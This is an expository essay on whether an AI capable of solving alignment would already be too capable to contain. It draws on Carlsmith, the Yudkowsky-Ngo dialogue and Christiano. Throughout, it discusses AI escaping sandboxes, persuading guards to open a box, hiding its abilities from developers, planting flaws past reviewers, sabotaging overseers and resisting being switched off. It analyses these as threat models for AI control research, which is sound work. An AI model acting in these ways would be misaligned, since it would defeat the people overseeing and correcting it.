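# Whether an AI capable of solving alignment is already too capable to contain

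## What the question means

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Nobody has solved it for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than human experts at nearly every intellectual task. One proposal is to build a capable AI, confine it so that it can do little harm, and have it research alignment. The usual objection is that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would also be clever enough to escape. People on both sides often use "solve" and "escape" loosely, and the answer depends on what they mean.

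### Oracles, containment and the reason to ask

Containment covers any limit on what an AI can reach or affect, such as an isolated computer, a narrow output channel or restricted permissions. Its classic form is the oracle, which the 2012 paper *Thinking inside the box* defines as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom groups confinement with other methods of "capability control". *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) summarises these methods, which include boxing the AI in, making it depend on rewards that humans hold, stunting it with poor hardware or data, and setting tripwires that shut it down. Bostrom's other group, "motivation selection", covers attempts to give the AI acceptable goals in the first place, and alignment research is mostly about this group. Under the proposal, developers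 use capability control to confine an AI because they cannot yet trust it, and hope it will teach them enough about motivation selection to build one they can trust.

The main reason to want an AI's help with alignment is speed. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops, one in which capable AIs do research that makes their successors more capable, and another in which their research makes their successors safe. If safety work has to wait for human labour while capabilities work does not, Carlsmith expects AI to outrun human control quickly, unless developers hold back its growth for a long time. Another argument is that a specialist AI researcher could come before a general AI, because AI research is a narrower job than everything a general AI might do. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* considers and rejects the plan of building an expert AI scientist,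 having it solve alignment, and then deploying safe general AI.

Using AI to do alignment research is no longer a fringe idea. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), call it a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, though they think it could go badly wrong. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in 2025 that AI able to automate much of AI research was plausibly a couple of years away, and discussed what would follow if the company came to rely on such systems for alignment. The systems people now have in mind would also be less confined than an oracle. The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine starts with agents that write code, run experiments and design tests of other models, once developers have confirmed that the agents are not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). These agents need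 computers to work on, so their containment has to allow them more access.

Carlsmith names three basic objections to the plan. Humans may be unable to tell good safety research from bad; an AI that wants power may sabotage the research; and an AI able to help may already be able to disempower humanity. Only the third is about the AI being too capable to contain. The other two matter here when they change how much ability the work needs, or how much of that work people can get out of a confined system.

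### What counts as solving alignment

The most demanding meaning is a full solution for superintelligence. In the opening essay of the same series, Carlsmith counts the problem as solved when people have built superintelligent agents, can safely get them to do the main things they are good for, have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, and have avoided a "loss of control", in which rogue AIs end up as the dominant actors on the planet. A full solution could be defined more strictly, to require methods that stay safe all the way up to the most powerful AI that physics allows, that let a careful developer keep pace with a reckless one, or that rule out loss of control forever. Carlsmith leaves these aside, partly because a first, minimal superintelligence that was safe could help with them. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, an earlier set of notes by Carlsmith, mentions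 a much less demanding, minimal version, which requires only getting one very advanced piece of technology out of an AI with a less than even chance that the AI kills everyone.

A second meaning of "solving alignment" is finding a method that works for the next model. The AI has to find training methods and checks that will keep its immediate successor aligned, or report that it can't. The successor then does the same for the model after it. This is the idea behind researcher Jan Leike's "alignment MVP", which is an AI just capable and aligned enough to speed up the alignment of more capable ones. How capable it must be depends on how much more capable the next model is.

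The third meaning is making a useful contribution, which AI has done for some time. Carlsmith's examples from early 2025 include grading model outputs during training, labelling a network's neurons, monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs that it is gaming its reward, and picking out experiment transcripts in which a model only pretends to be aligned. The *AI-Assisted Alignment* page on the forum LessWrong covers everything from such weak tools to advanced AI doing original research.

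A pessimist can accept the neuron-labelling example without weakening their case, since their claim is about the first or second meaning, or about whether contributions of the third kind will ever add up to either. Because the term is so broad, someone defending the plan may mistakenly picture a brilliant researcher when judging whether the AI will be useful, and a neuron-labeller when judging whether it will be dangerous. A fair test has to assess the usefulness and danger of the same system.

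### What counts as too capable to contain

The weakest meaning of "too capable to contain" is that the AI can escape one particular sandbox. It might exploit a flaw in the software that isolates it, or find an exposed password, and reach a machine it was not supposed to access. Such an escape is evidence about both the AI's abilities and the sandbox's security. The operators may notice within the hour, shut the system down and fix the vulnerability.

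An escaped AI would then have to avoid being stopped, which is harder. It would probably need computers to run on, a way to pay for or steal them, and the ability to evade or defeat the people looking for it. Mateusz, a researcher at the group Convergence Analysis, calls a system "interruptible" if operators would notice its bad effects and could halt them before the damage became unacceptable. An AI might escape all of a laboratory's containment and still be interruptible. Staying free would take far less work for AIs that humans had already put in charge of companies, courts and armies than for an AI locked in a high-security environment and not being used for anything. Carlsmith points out that loss of control could begin in either situation.

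In the strongest sense, "too capable to contain" means that the AI could defeat any restriction that still lets useful answers out. Engineers could in principle seal a computer off entirely, but then the AI would be useless. Once people act on the AI's output, it can affect the world through that output. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, Bostrom argues that even limiting a superintelligence to a minimal communication channel cannot fully guarantee safety.

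Alfonseca and colleagues go further and offer a proof that containment is impossible in principle. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm humans and lets it act otherwise. Suppose a procedure could always tell whether running any given program on any given input would do harm. Take any program T, and write a new program that runs T and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T finishes, so the procedure could tell whether any given program will finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that, so no procedure can always tell whether a program will do harm.

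The proof is sound, but it has less to do with confined AI than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but not a cautious one that blocks everything harmful along with many harmless things. A box that lets out only short, checkable answers is cautious in this way. The same argument applies to unintelligent programs, and the authors note that people run billions of ordinary programs without any formal guarantee of safety. Because the result holds at every level of ability, it cannot be used to determine the level at which an AI becomes too capable to contain. Answering that requires facts about particular systems and particular boxes.

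### Being able to escape and being inclined to

All three meanings concern what an AI could do if it tried, not whether it would try. Carlsmith uses "sweet spot" only for AIs that can radically improve safety but have no option of disempowering humanity, given the precautions in force. Beyond the sweet spot is what he calls the "spicy zone", where AIs do have that option and people rely on them not to take it. He thinks work can continue there only if developers have made enough progress on the AIs' motives, but that progress is a large part of what the confined AI was meant to provide.

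Some people have hoped to avoid the issue by building AI with no inclinations. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, proposed "tool AI", which would work out the best course of action and display it, much as a map program displays a route. Karnofsky argued that such a system has no wants, so there is nothing in it to trap. *Bounded AI might be viable* (Mateusz, 2025) collects the standard replies: owners will want the tool to act for itself because that is more useful, the word "tool" is vague enough to let them do this without admitting it, and a capable system pursuing a goal has its own reasons to become more of an agent. These arguments all concern inclination, but an oracle with no desire to leave its box could still have all the skills needed to do so, and it would count as too capable to contain even if it never left.

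### Two sets of capability profiles

An AI's capability profile is its level on each of many separate skills, such as proving theorems, finding software flaws, and judging what a particular person will believe. For a given piece of alignment work and a given form of containment, let U be the set of profiles that suffice for the work, and let D be the set that suffice to defeat the containment and do serious harm. A profile is reachable if developers could produce a system with it using methods they have or can soon get.

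The pessimist holds that every reachable profile in U is also in D, and the optimist holds that at least one is not. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended something close to the pessimist's view in a 2021 dialogue with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Without the word "reachable", the optimist would be trivially right, since one can always imagine a machine that prints a correct theory of alignment and can do nothing else. Somebody has to know how to make such a machine. They also need good grounds for thinking that the machine they made is outside D, and a test of its abilities may miss some.

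If ability were a single quantity, the answer would depend on two thresholds. The usefulness threshold, u, is the least ability needed for the work, and the danger threshold, d, is the least needed to defeat the containment and do serious harm. The optimistic case requires u to be lower than d, but a small gap may not help much. If ability rises at a steady rate r, the time between the thresholds is (d − u)/r. Carlsmith treats the worry that developers will pass too quickly through the range between them, the "sweet spot", as distinct from the worry that no such range exists. One reader commented on the essay that the single scale was an obvious oversimplification, though a reasonable one for a toy model. Carlsmith agreed that it left things out but kept it for simplicity.

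With many skills, the answer depends on how closely they rise together. In an invented example with two skills scored from 0 to 10, the alignment work needs 7 in research and an escape needs 6 in hacking. A system with 8 in research and 3 in hacking would be useful and safe. But if every known way of training a model up to 7 in research also takes it past 6 in hacking, no one knows how to build that system, and the pessimist is right about this case. If the two skills always rise together, the problem reduces to a single scale.

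Mateusz similarly describes a "Goldilocks zone" of capability profiles that are strong enough to be valuable but too weak in certain areas to be catastrophic. In early 2025, Mateusz could point to evidence both for and against such profiles being possible. OpenAI's o1 models, trained for reasoning, did worse than the older GPT-4o on some language tasks, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very useful to biologists but does not threaten containment. However, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common core of intelligence, although conditions such as dyslexia and dyscalculia can impair one ability without affecting the rest. None of this evidence is about alignment research. Mateusz excludes that field, apart from subtasks that humans can reliably check, arguing that nobody can set safe bounds for an AI in a domain they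 understand so poorly.

Four things could open or widen a gap between U and D. The first is an easier task, which makes U larger. Finding a method to align only the next model may take less ability than finding a full solution, and finding a checkable part of that method may take less still. The second is using many copies of a modestly capable AI, which might do over a long time what would otherwise take one far more capable AI. But the containment then has to hold all the copies at once, and they may be able to do together what none could do alone.

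Developers could also try to keep dangerous skills out of training or remove them later. How well this works will depend on the AI's job. Mateusz imagines a laboratory assistant that searches for drugs and doesn't need to be persuasive or know how to copy itself to another computer. This is harder to do for a programming assistant, because the dangerous skills include planting hidden flaws in software, and a good programmer knows a lot about such flaws.

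Finally, stronger containment, such as better isolation and closer monitoring, makes D smaller without changing the AI, and Carlsmith suggests that AI labour could help to build it. Stronger containment can also make U smaller, because an agent that cannot run experiments must be a better theorist to get the same result, and one that can answer only yes or no may have to be very good at choosing what to say yes to.

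## The argument that solving alignment takes a dangerous level of ability

In September 2021 Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed how hard alignment is in two long sessions on Discord. Nate Soares, who moderated, and Yudkowsky both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded. Ngo began with one reason for his optimism. He agreed that humans would struggle to align arbitrarily capable AIs, but he expected AIs to be doing most of the alignment work by then. Much of the conversation was about whether an AI could do that work without already being dangerous to run.

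Yudkowsky later asked readers not to summarise the dialogue by stating his "main idea", because what he says in such conversations depends on where the other person gets stuck. His remarks are therefore best read as replies to Ngo, and some answer objections that Yudkowsky might never have raised himself.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky expected that once somebody learned how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, there would be at best three months to two years in which only a few groups had it. After that, too many people would have code that could destroy the world if they ran it on enough hardware. One of the first groups would therefore have to use its AI to prevent this, which he calls a "pivotal act". His stock example is to build tiny self-replicating machines that melt every GPU, the kind of chip that AI runs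 on. He doesn't propose to do this, and says he has something easier to align in mind, but the example shows roughly how much power he thinks a pivotal act would take. He also thinks it would take superintelligence, because he knows of no pivotal act that people could carry out now.

Ngo suggested another pivotal act: making progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would mean operating an AI in "extremely dangerous regimes", and that anyone able to do so safely should first carry out some other pivotal act, using less advanced alignment methods. Ngo called this a crux, a point on which his wider view depended. Yudkowsky considered an AI that engineers nanosystems lethally dangerous, but thought an AI that solves alignment would be worse, because it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

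The AI ability required depends heavily on the deadline. A group with twenty years could use slow help from a mediocre AI, but with only a few months it would need one that far outpaced human researchers. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argues that building something safe but weak, such as a sponge, does not stop another company from destroying the world six months later. He also argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning acts that a harmlessly weak AI could perform and that people cannot already perform without it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that AIs could speed up alignment research well before they could do anything so drastic.

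Ngo thought that talk of pivotal acts assumed doom by default, and he proposed two gentler alternatives. AI might help monitor AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to cooperate without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it might produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs that frightened political leaders into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky thought that countries would never agree to enough monitoring, and that an AI able to produce sufficiently compelling arguments would have to be superhuman at manipulation, which he considered about the worst domain to align. His second reply applies better to arguments that would persuade people whether or not they were true than to demonstrations. Researchers who catch a model sabotaging its overseers can show people the evidence without superhuman rhetoric, and if that gave people ten more years, a much less capable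 AI might be useful.

### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky did not lay out a single argument in the dialogue, but his replies and *AGI Ruin* contain most of the material for one:

1. Solving hard problems, in any domain, means searching through possible plans for ones that score well.
2. Training tends to find general methods, so an AI that acquires one skill also acquires its close relatives.
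3. Alignment research requires thinking about AI code and human psychology, and an AI that understands these well can easily find ways to do harm.
4. Any output that people act on has effects in the world, so an AI can do harm even if it only answers questions.
5. Designing something that stays secure against a superintelligence requires superhuman thinking about how to attack it.

If all of these are true, an AI able to solve alignment would have the skills to defeat its containment. Yudkowsky makes this claim about the AIs that developers will build first, using methods like today's and with little time, not about every possible AI. He told Ngo that his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could even build a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5.

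### Searching for plans

Ngo suggested that an AI could understand the world better than people do while being much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large goals and being able to pursue them for a long time. Such an AI might write plans and leave people to carry them out. Yudkowsky replied that a system is dangerous because of the work it can do, regardless of how it does it. A plan that reliably achieves something difficult has to account for obstacles and include ways around them, whoever wrote it. Soares later compared such a plan to a laser, in which all the light points the same way. He added that the mathematics behind this view implies that a good plan must be aimed at something, but does not determine what.

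Ngo then imagined an AI that plans only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that it would be somewhat safer, if anyone could build it. But he replied that its operators could describe the real world to it as another hypothetical, and it would then plan for the real world without any internal change. This is a good reply about containment, because the planner has the same skill whether or not it cares about the result.

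An AI can be good at search without being dangerous. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction to extinction risk from AI, uses the chess program Stockfish to illustrate goal-oriented behaviour. Stockfish keeps trying to win and changes its tactics when an opponent gets in the way. MIRI acknowledges that this doesn't make it a superintelligence. It doesn't make it a threat to containment either, because Stockfish can only search through chess moves. An AI that searches for better ways to train neural networks would be safe for the same reason, unless it could also search for ways to get past its operators or take over the computers it runs on. Whether it could do that depends on how far skills carry over from one domain to another.

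### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky illustrated this with an AI that drives red cars. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they couldn't make it very good at driving red cars and leave it unable to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. He accepted that an AI able to drive only red cars was possible in principle, but he expected the first good red-car driver that training produced to drive blue cars well too.

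Yudkowsky had several pieces of evidence. Humans have a visual cortex but no part of the brain for designing cars, yet they design them. Natural selection rewarded their ancestors for things like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting minds later built nuclear power plants. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to need separate training in many domains, but GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, turned out to be more general than even Yudkowsky had argued in that debate.

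Ngo wondered whether an AI trained on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing if it ran for a month, much as GPT-3 lost track of long texts. It could then do useful science but be bad at conspiring. Yudkowsky offered a counterexample, the language model Transformer-XL, which he remembered being trained on passages of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and then handling about 4,000. Developers also have a commercial reason to overcome this limitation. MIRI points out in *The Problem* that there is strong demand for AI that can pursue long-term objectives, and that companies are trying to meet it.

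According to Ngo, humans are a poor guide to what training will do. The genome is too small to pass on what parents have learned, so every child has to learn it again, and this favours flexible learners. Humans also evolved by surviving in a harsh world, with very little selection for doing science. Ngo concluded that it should be much easier to train an AI to match Einstein at science than to match him at taking over the world. Yudkowsky thought this was true in a broad sense, but that people who don't know what the two skills have in common will overestimate how far they can push one without getting the other. Ngo pointed out that ignorance can also lead people to assume that abilities are linked when they merely happen to occur together in humans. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that people who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that any mind that can see can also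 hear.

So ignorance on its own isn't evidence for either side. The metaphor doesn't help much either, because red and blue cars are almost identical. Alignment research and escaping from a laboratory might be that similar, or they might be more like driving a car and flying a plane, which use some of the same abilities but are learned separately. Yudkowsky wasn't sure he could explain how he knew which comparison was right, and said people might need to work through exercises to see it.

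Experience since 2021 supports part of his view. Broad training has produced AIs with broad abilities, and they often do well at tasks they weren't specifically trained for. But their abilities are uneven, and MIRI now expects weak AIs to have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". An AI could therefore be useful while lacking a dangerous skill, at least while AIs are weak. MIRI predicts that strong AIs will fall well outside the human range.

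### AI code and human psychology

By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, and much of that code was for building and testing AI. Yudkowsky had described this use of AI as more dangerous than using it to engineer nanosystems. It became routine before any AI could engineer a nanosystem, and it has not caused human extinction.

This refutes the ranking, at least if "write AI code for us" means what it appears to mean. AI code can be anything from a script that plots a graph to a new way of building a mind, and these require very different amounts of skill. Ngo argued in the dialogue that good science requires much less impact on the world than running a company does. Yudkowsky replied that the amount of impact mattered less than the underlying machinery needed to have any. He added that people in the sixteenth century would have found making a single mRNA vaccine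 hardly easier than making a hundred million. Ngo answered that an AI could have just a little of the ability to reason about its effects on the world. Coding has gone more as Ngo's answer would suggest, since AI could do a little of it at first and then more, and people found each improvement useful.

Other parts of the premise still hold. An AI that solved alignment would presumably have to invent designs that no human has thought of, whereas much of the code that AI writes today implements ideas that people already had. There has been no catastrophe, but some of these AIs may have had dangerous abilities that they didn't use. An AI that edits a company's training and monitoring software is also changing the systems that the company relies on to contain it. Developers have managed this work so far, but it could become dangerous as the AIs improve.

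The case that an AI would need to know a lot about human psychology is weaker. Yudkowsky did not explain in the dialogue why it would. One possible reason is that alignment means doing what people intend, so an AI has to know what they intend. But the standard he sets in *AGI Ruin* is much lower than perfect agreement with human values. He would accept an AI that performs a pivotal feat with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

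He also describes two approaches to alignment there. One is to build an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want after careful reflection, which surely requires a deep understanding of people. The other is to build a "corrigible" AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off even though its goals differ from theirs. Yudkowsky thinks this is also beyond current methods, because an AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, since it couldn't achieve the goal afterward. But corrigibility is a problem about goals and planning in general, and an AI might make progress on it without knowing very much about the human mind.

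Some alignment research needs even less ability. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith suggests automating empirical work first, then using the automated researchers to test and improve ways of supervising AIs and detecting scheming. This would help people automate the rest of the field. An AI doing this work would need to know a lot about how models behave, including how they deceive people, but not necessarily how to manipulate the people in charge of it.

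### Outputs that people act on

Ngo had hoped that solving intellectual problems would be safer than trying to achieve outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output has outcomes. If an AI designs a dangerous molecule, it makes no obvious difference whether the AI sends the DNA sequence directly to a laboratory or a person reads the sequence and types it into an email.

He is right that a human intermediary is no protection if they don't understand what they are passing on. But people can refuse to act on something they understand and dislike. An AI that explains a training method clearly, so that a researcher can try it on a small model, has fewer ways to do harm than one whose designs go straight to a factory.

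Yudkowsky doubts that people could have this kind of understanding when it matters most. *AGI Ruin* argues that any pivotal plan must rely on things people don't know, since otherwise they could have made the plan themselves, and so they can't foresee all its consequences. Yudkowsky joked to Ngo that he could write a perfectly safe program that printed a high-level plan for saving the world, which was to have Ngo save it. That plan would be useless because it leaves all the difficult thinking to Ngo. Being unable to foresee consequences is a serious problem for plans that unfold in a complicated world. It is less serious for research results that people can check but couldn't have found, much as someone can recognise the right answer to a crossword clue they couldn't solve. The argument holds only if alignment research consists mostly of results that people can't check, which doesn't follow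 from the fact that outputs have effects.

Ngo also asked whether training could produce an AI that spent 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky said that an AI capable of designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. That seems right for such a powerful AI, but a mediocre one could spend all its time plotting and still fail. Yudkowsky thought that people could probably safely take some outputs from an AGI at the level of a "village idiot" trained only on subjects like mathematics, and he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. The danger of an output therefore depends on how capable the AI is, and people acting on that output doesn't show that an AI good enough for alignment research is too capable.

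In practice, people often give AIs much more access than an oracle would have. The AI researcher Yann LeCun predicted in 2023 that companies would never connect such systems to the internet and let them do whatever they wanted. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites Truth Terminal as a counterexample, an AI that could post whatever it liked on Twitter and so had little containment to escape.

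### Thinking like an attacker

Yudkowsky never quite stated the premise about security in the dialogue. He came closest when Ngo proposed training AIs to have short attention spans. Yudkowsky said that anyone with a "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a safeguard could fail, could think of many problems with this. For example, information about past events might leak into the data the AI saw later and get around the limit. But he added that such a limit might sometimes be good enough. In *AGI Ruin* he warns that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. He also writes that human operators are not secure, so confinement can only work on relatively weak AIs.

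All this is a good reason for alignment researchers to think about attacks, but it doesn't follow that they have to be superhuman at it. Defenders can sometimes take away an attacker's options without outthinking them. Unplugging a computer from the network stops every attack over the network, including those nobody has invented yet. Similarly, if a training method prevented an AI from becoming hostile, its designers wouldn't have to predict everything a hostile AI might try.

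Nobody has such a method, however, and alignment may be more like ordinary software security. Companies have been fixing security flaws for decades and still have more to fix, partly because they keep adding new features. If researchers have to find and fix an AI's failures one at a time, then making a superintelligence safe could mean finding flaws that only a superintelligence would notice. The example of the red and blue cars is also more convincing here than elsewhere, because an AI that is good at designing tests to catch deceptive models probably knows a lot about how to pass them.

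### What weak systems can teach

*AGI Ruin* also gives a different argument for needing great ability, based on the limits of experiments. Yudkowsky calls an AI "passively safe" if it is too weak to do great harm whatever its goals are. Researchers can experiment on such AIs freely, but he expects that many of the problems of superintelligence won't show up in them. For instance, an AI may behave well until it has a real chance to overthrow its operators, and if it takes that chance, the researchers don't get another try.

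In a later comment, Yudkowsky denied someone's claim that he thought alignment could be solved on paper. He thinks neither theory nor experiments on passively safe systems will be enough, and that humanity should "back off" and make people more intelligent before it continues.

If he is right about experiments, the usefulness threshold rises a lot, whatever the research involves. Human researchers achieve a lot by trial and error. A researcher who can't test an idea in the conditions that matter has to get it right first time, which takes far better judgement. How much better depends on the gap in capability between the current model and the one being aligned. If the next model is only slightly more capable, experiments on the current one should be quite informative. They would be much less informative for someone trying to go directly from the current model to aligning a superintelligence.

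Soares expected a sudden change at some point. After the dialogue, Soares wrote that AIs like GPT-3, which had memorised huge numbers of shallow patterns, would neither save the world nor destroy it, and that the real difficulties would start once AIs could make much deeper plans. Soares admitted to being surprised already by how far shallow AI had come. The AIs that now write most of the companies' code are descendants of GPT-3, with a lot of extra training by trial and error. If they are still shallow, then shallow AI is far more useful than Soares expected. If they have become deep planners, the change has been gradual enough for people to study it as it happened. Either possibility is evidence that no sudden change has happened so far, though one could still come.

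### How intelligent the AI would have to be

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts. The company disbanded the team ten months after announcing it. In their book for general readers, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI at this level could not solve alignment, and would say so if it were honest. They think the job needs an AI more intelligent than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such an AI before alignment is solved. *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, the online companion to the book's eleventh chapter, lists "Can't we just direct AI to solve the problem for us?" among the questions the book answers.

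MIRI's *The Problem* takes the same position, calling plans to align superintelligence with unaligned AIs "unsound" for reasons similar to Yudkowsky's in 2021. MIRI holds that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, and that whatever makes a superintelligence dangerous also makes it work. It thinks human researchers could easily need several generations to solve alignment. An AI that did the same work in a year or two would have to be extraordinarily productive, but it might only need to be very fast, without having deeper insights than any human.

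Other researchers think the problem is far easier. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no more progress on alignment. Transformer itself says some of the biggest problems are far from solved. But if the optimists are right, an AI much less capable than a genius could do most of the remaining work.

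Even Yudkowsky has not always said that solving alignment takes an AI far beyond human ability. Near the end of his second session with Ngo, he said that building a friendly AI was the only thing he could think of that someone barely smarter than a human could do to change the world's prospects. He had once tried to arrange for people to do that. He objected that giving the job to an AI would be a chicken-and-egg problem, since the AI would already have to be fully aligned. His later advice to make people more intelligent also assumes that some enhanced humans could solve alignment, although he didn't say how enhanced they would have to be. If an AI only slightly smarter than a human would be capable enough, his objection is about trusting its work and doesn't show that it could escape.

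## The argument that useful help comes before danger

Ngo and Christiano accept that some future AI could be too capable to contain. Unlike Yudkowsky, they expect AIs to do valuable alignment research before then, while still too weak, or too uneven in their abilities, to defeat their supervisors. Ngo's reasons are mostly about what training rewards, and Christiano's are about how gradually AIs improve.

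### Training for science rather than power

Ngo wrote up his own views later in September 2021. After listing hard problems that narrow AI had already solved, he predicted that AIs would become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while still far from general. He argued partly from chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to human brains and who separated from humans recently by evolutionary standards. He therefore doubted that humans had acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking. He thought humans did better because they have bigger brains, grow up surrounded by culture, and have small adaptations that help them learn from each other, such as infants' interest in language and imitation. If so, chimpanzees are fairly intelligent in general but did not evolve to apply their intelligence to technology.

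Ngo then claimed that a species with a chimpanzee's general intelligence would be better at science than humans are if it were as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. He had earlier told Yudkowsky that science would be easier to train than competing for power, because humans evolved to compete for power rather than to do science. He now predicted that if an AI trained only to answer questions matched humans at that, it would be very hard to get it to match them at acting in the world without further training. He thought this would be more like teaching science to chimpanzees than like teaching an adult a new subject.

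Another researcher, commenting on Ngo's notes, found this unintuitive because predicting the world and influencing it may have much more in common than chimpanzee social life and science do. That seems right for many questions. Someone who can predict how a manager will react to bad news already knows a lot about how to deliver it. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of wars, frauds and office politics, so they pick up some of what people learned through evolution. Ngo's argument is stronger for an AI that learns from material further removed from human conflict, such as proofs.

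The argument also depends on how companies train AIs. Ngo thought most of the risk of catastrophe came from AIs rewarded for achieving long-term goals in rich environments. He expected such AIs to be a long way off, because feedback from the real world is slow and good artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky replied that building these environments would not delay developers much. By 2026 companies were selling agents that could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The leading systems are no longer trained only to answer questions, though this is still a long way from training an AI to accumulate power.

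Developers could choose to build a more limited AI. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, suggests an AI that can help with alignment research but doesn't understand human psychology, or one whose aims extend only a few hours into the future. Another option is to train an AI to write the code that a particular person would write, instead of whatever code best achieves a goal. According to the post, AIs without such limits will probably be more useful eventually, so competition would push companies towards them. A limited AI researcher might also do a lot of work on making AI more capable. It would be safe itself, but somebody would then build an unsafe AI sooner.

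### Christiano's case for gradual improvement

Christiano's argument doesn't depend on AIs having uneven abilities. In 2022 he answered *AGI Ruin* with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a long list of short points that he mostly states without argument. He thinks Yudkowsky expects AIs to improve themselves extremely fast before they can make superhuman contributions to anything else, including alignment. Christiano expects AIs to improve themselves through ordinary research and development, much as humans improve them. On this view, each generation is somewhat better at this work than the last, so no AI suddenly becomes "smart enough to improve itself".

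If abilities grow like this, AIs should gradually become useful for alignment. Christiano expected them to be able to suggest ideas, notice problems with those ideas and propose changes, in a small way, well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could double it, he thought they could greatly speed up alignment research too. He also expected early AIs to carry out impressive projects by learning small tasks with quick feedback and combining them in large collaborations, which would involve many humans at first. An AI in such a collaboration might contribute a great deal without being able to plan the whole project or an escape.

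Christiano thinks AI will become both useful and dangerous at lower levels of capability than Yudkowsky's examples suggest, and that it will become useful first. He expects that before any AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, other AIs will either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research.

An AI might hide what it can do while it waits for an opportunity. Christiano replies that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which selects against any AI that holds back, so people should see slightly less impressive feats before nanotechnology. This is a good reply for skills that training rewards, but it is less reassuring about escaping. Companies don't deliberately reward that skill, so an AI might get better at it without anyone noticing.

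Christiano concedes that early help "doesn't make the problem go away", and he asks why AIs should be expected to solve alignment if humans can't. He concludes only that self-improving AI doesn't quickly put people in a lethal situation, because it speeds up work on alignment as well as on capabilities. Speeding up both may not be enough. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away at the current pace and a solution to alignment is twenty. If AI doubles the speed of both, the danger arrives in five years and the solution in ten, which is still too late. For the solution to arrive first, AI would have to speed up alignment more than capabilities, or people would have to slow capabilities down.

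There are reasons to doubt that either will happen by default. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so their failures won't force them to solve it in time. He also expects little time between weak and very strong AI, and thinks AIs could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it in a few years.

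### Ten Terry Taos in a box

LessWrong commenters responding to *AGI Ruin* discussed a more concrete version of the plan. One argued that a pivotal act should take less intelligence than escaping from any box, which would leave a range where an AI is useful but can't get out. The commenter imagined a future language model writing an alignment textbook as good as "10 Terry Taos working for 20 years" could produce, meaning 200 years of work by one of the world's leading mathematicians. Human experts would then check the book.

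The commenter put the threshold for escape above the one for usefulness because humans evolved to resist manipulation and deception but not to do mathematics. An AI improving evenly at everything should therefore beat humans at mathematics long before it beats them at deception. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. The operators could have the AI write several textbooks, resetting it before each so that it has no knowledge of the others, and compare them. They could also vary the question, ask different models, or switch off parts of the network to see what changed.

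Another commenter was suspicious of the idea. They expected that by the time an AI could design working nanotechnology, it would be far better than humans at hacking and able to model its operators. They also thought persuading an operator to open the box would be much easier than solving alignment. Yudkowsky had reportedly done it while playing a confined AI in text conversations with volunteers who played the guard. The commenter added that most alignment research involves puzzling over agents that try to build other agents, with deception as part of the subject, rather than proving difficult theorems.

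The point about the guard is a strong objection to a box that any one person can open. But an AI writing a textbook can't try one argument, see how the reader reacts and try another, as it could with a guard, and its readers needn't be able to release it. To do harm, it would have to plant a flaw that got past all the reviewers and still mattered when somebody used the book. That could be harder than writing an honest textbook. Christiano likewise argues that in almost every field of research, checking work is much easier than producing it.

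However, the safeguards are weaker than they sound. Because ten copies of one model have the same knowledge and inclinations, they aren't independent and might all hide the same flaw without communicating. A correct proof shows only that a theorem follows from its assumptions. The reviewers would still have to judge whether the theorem describes the AI they are going to build, which is harder than checking the proof.

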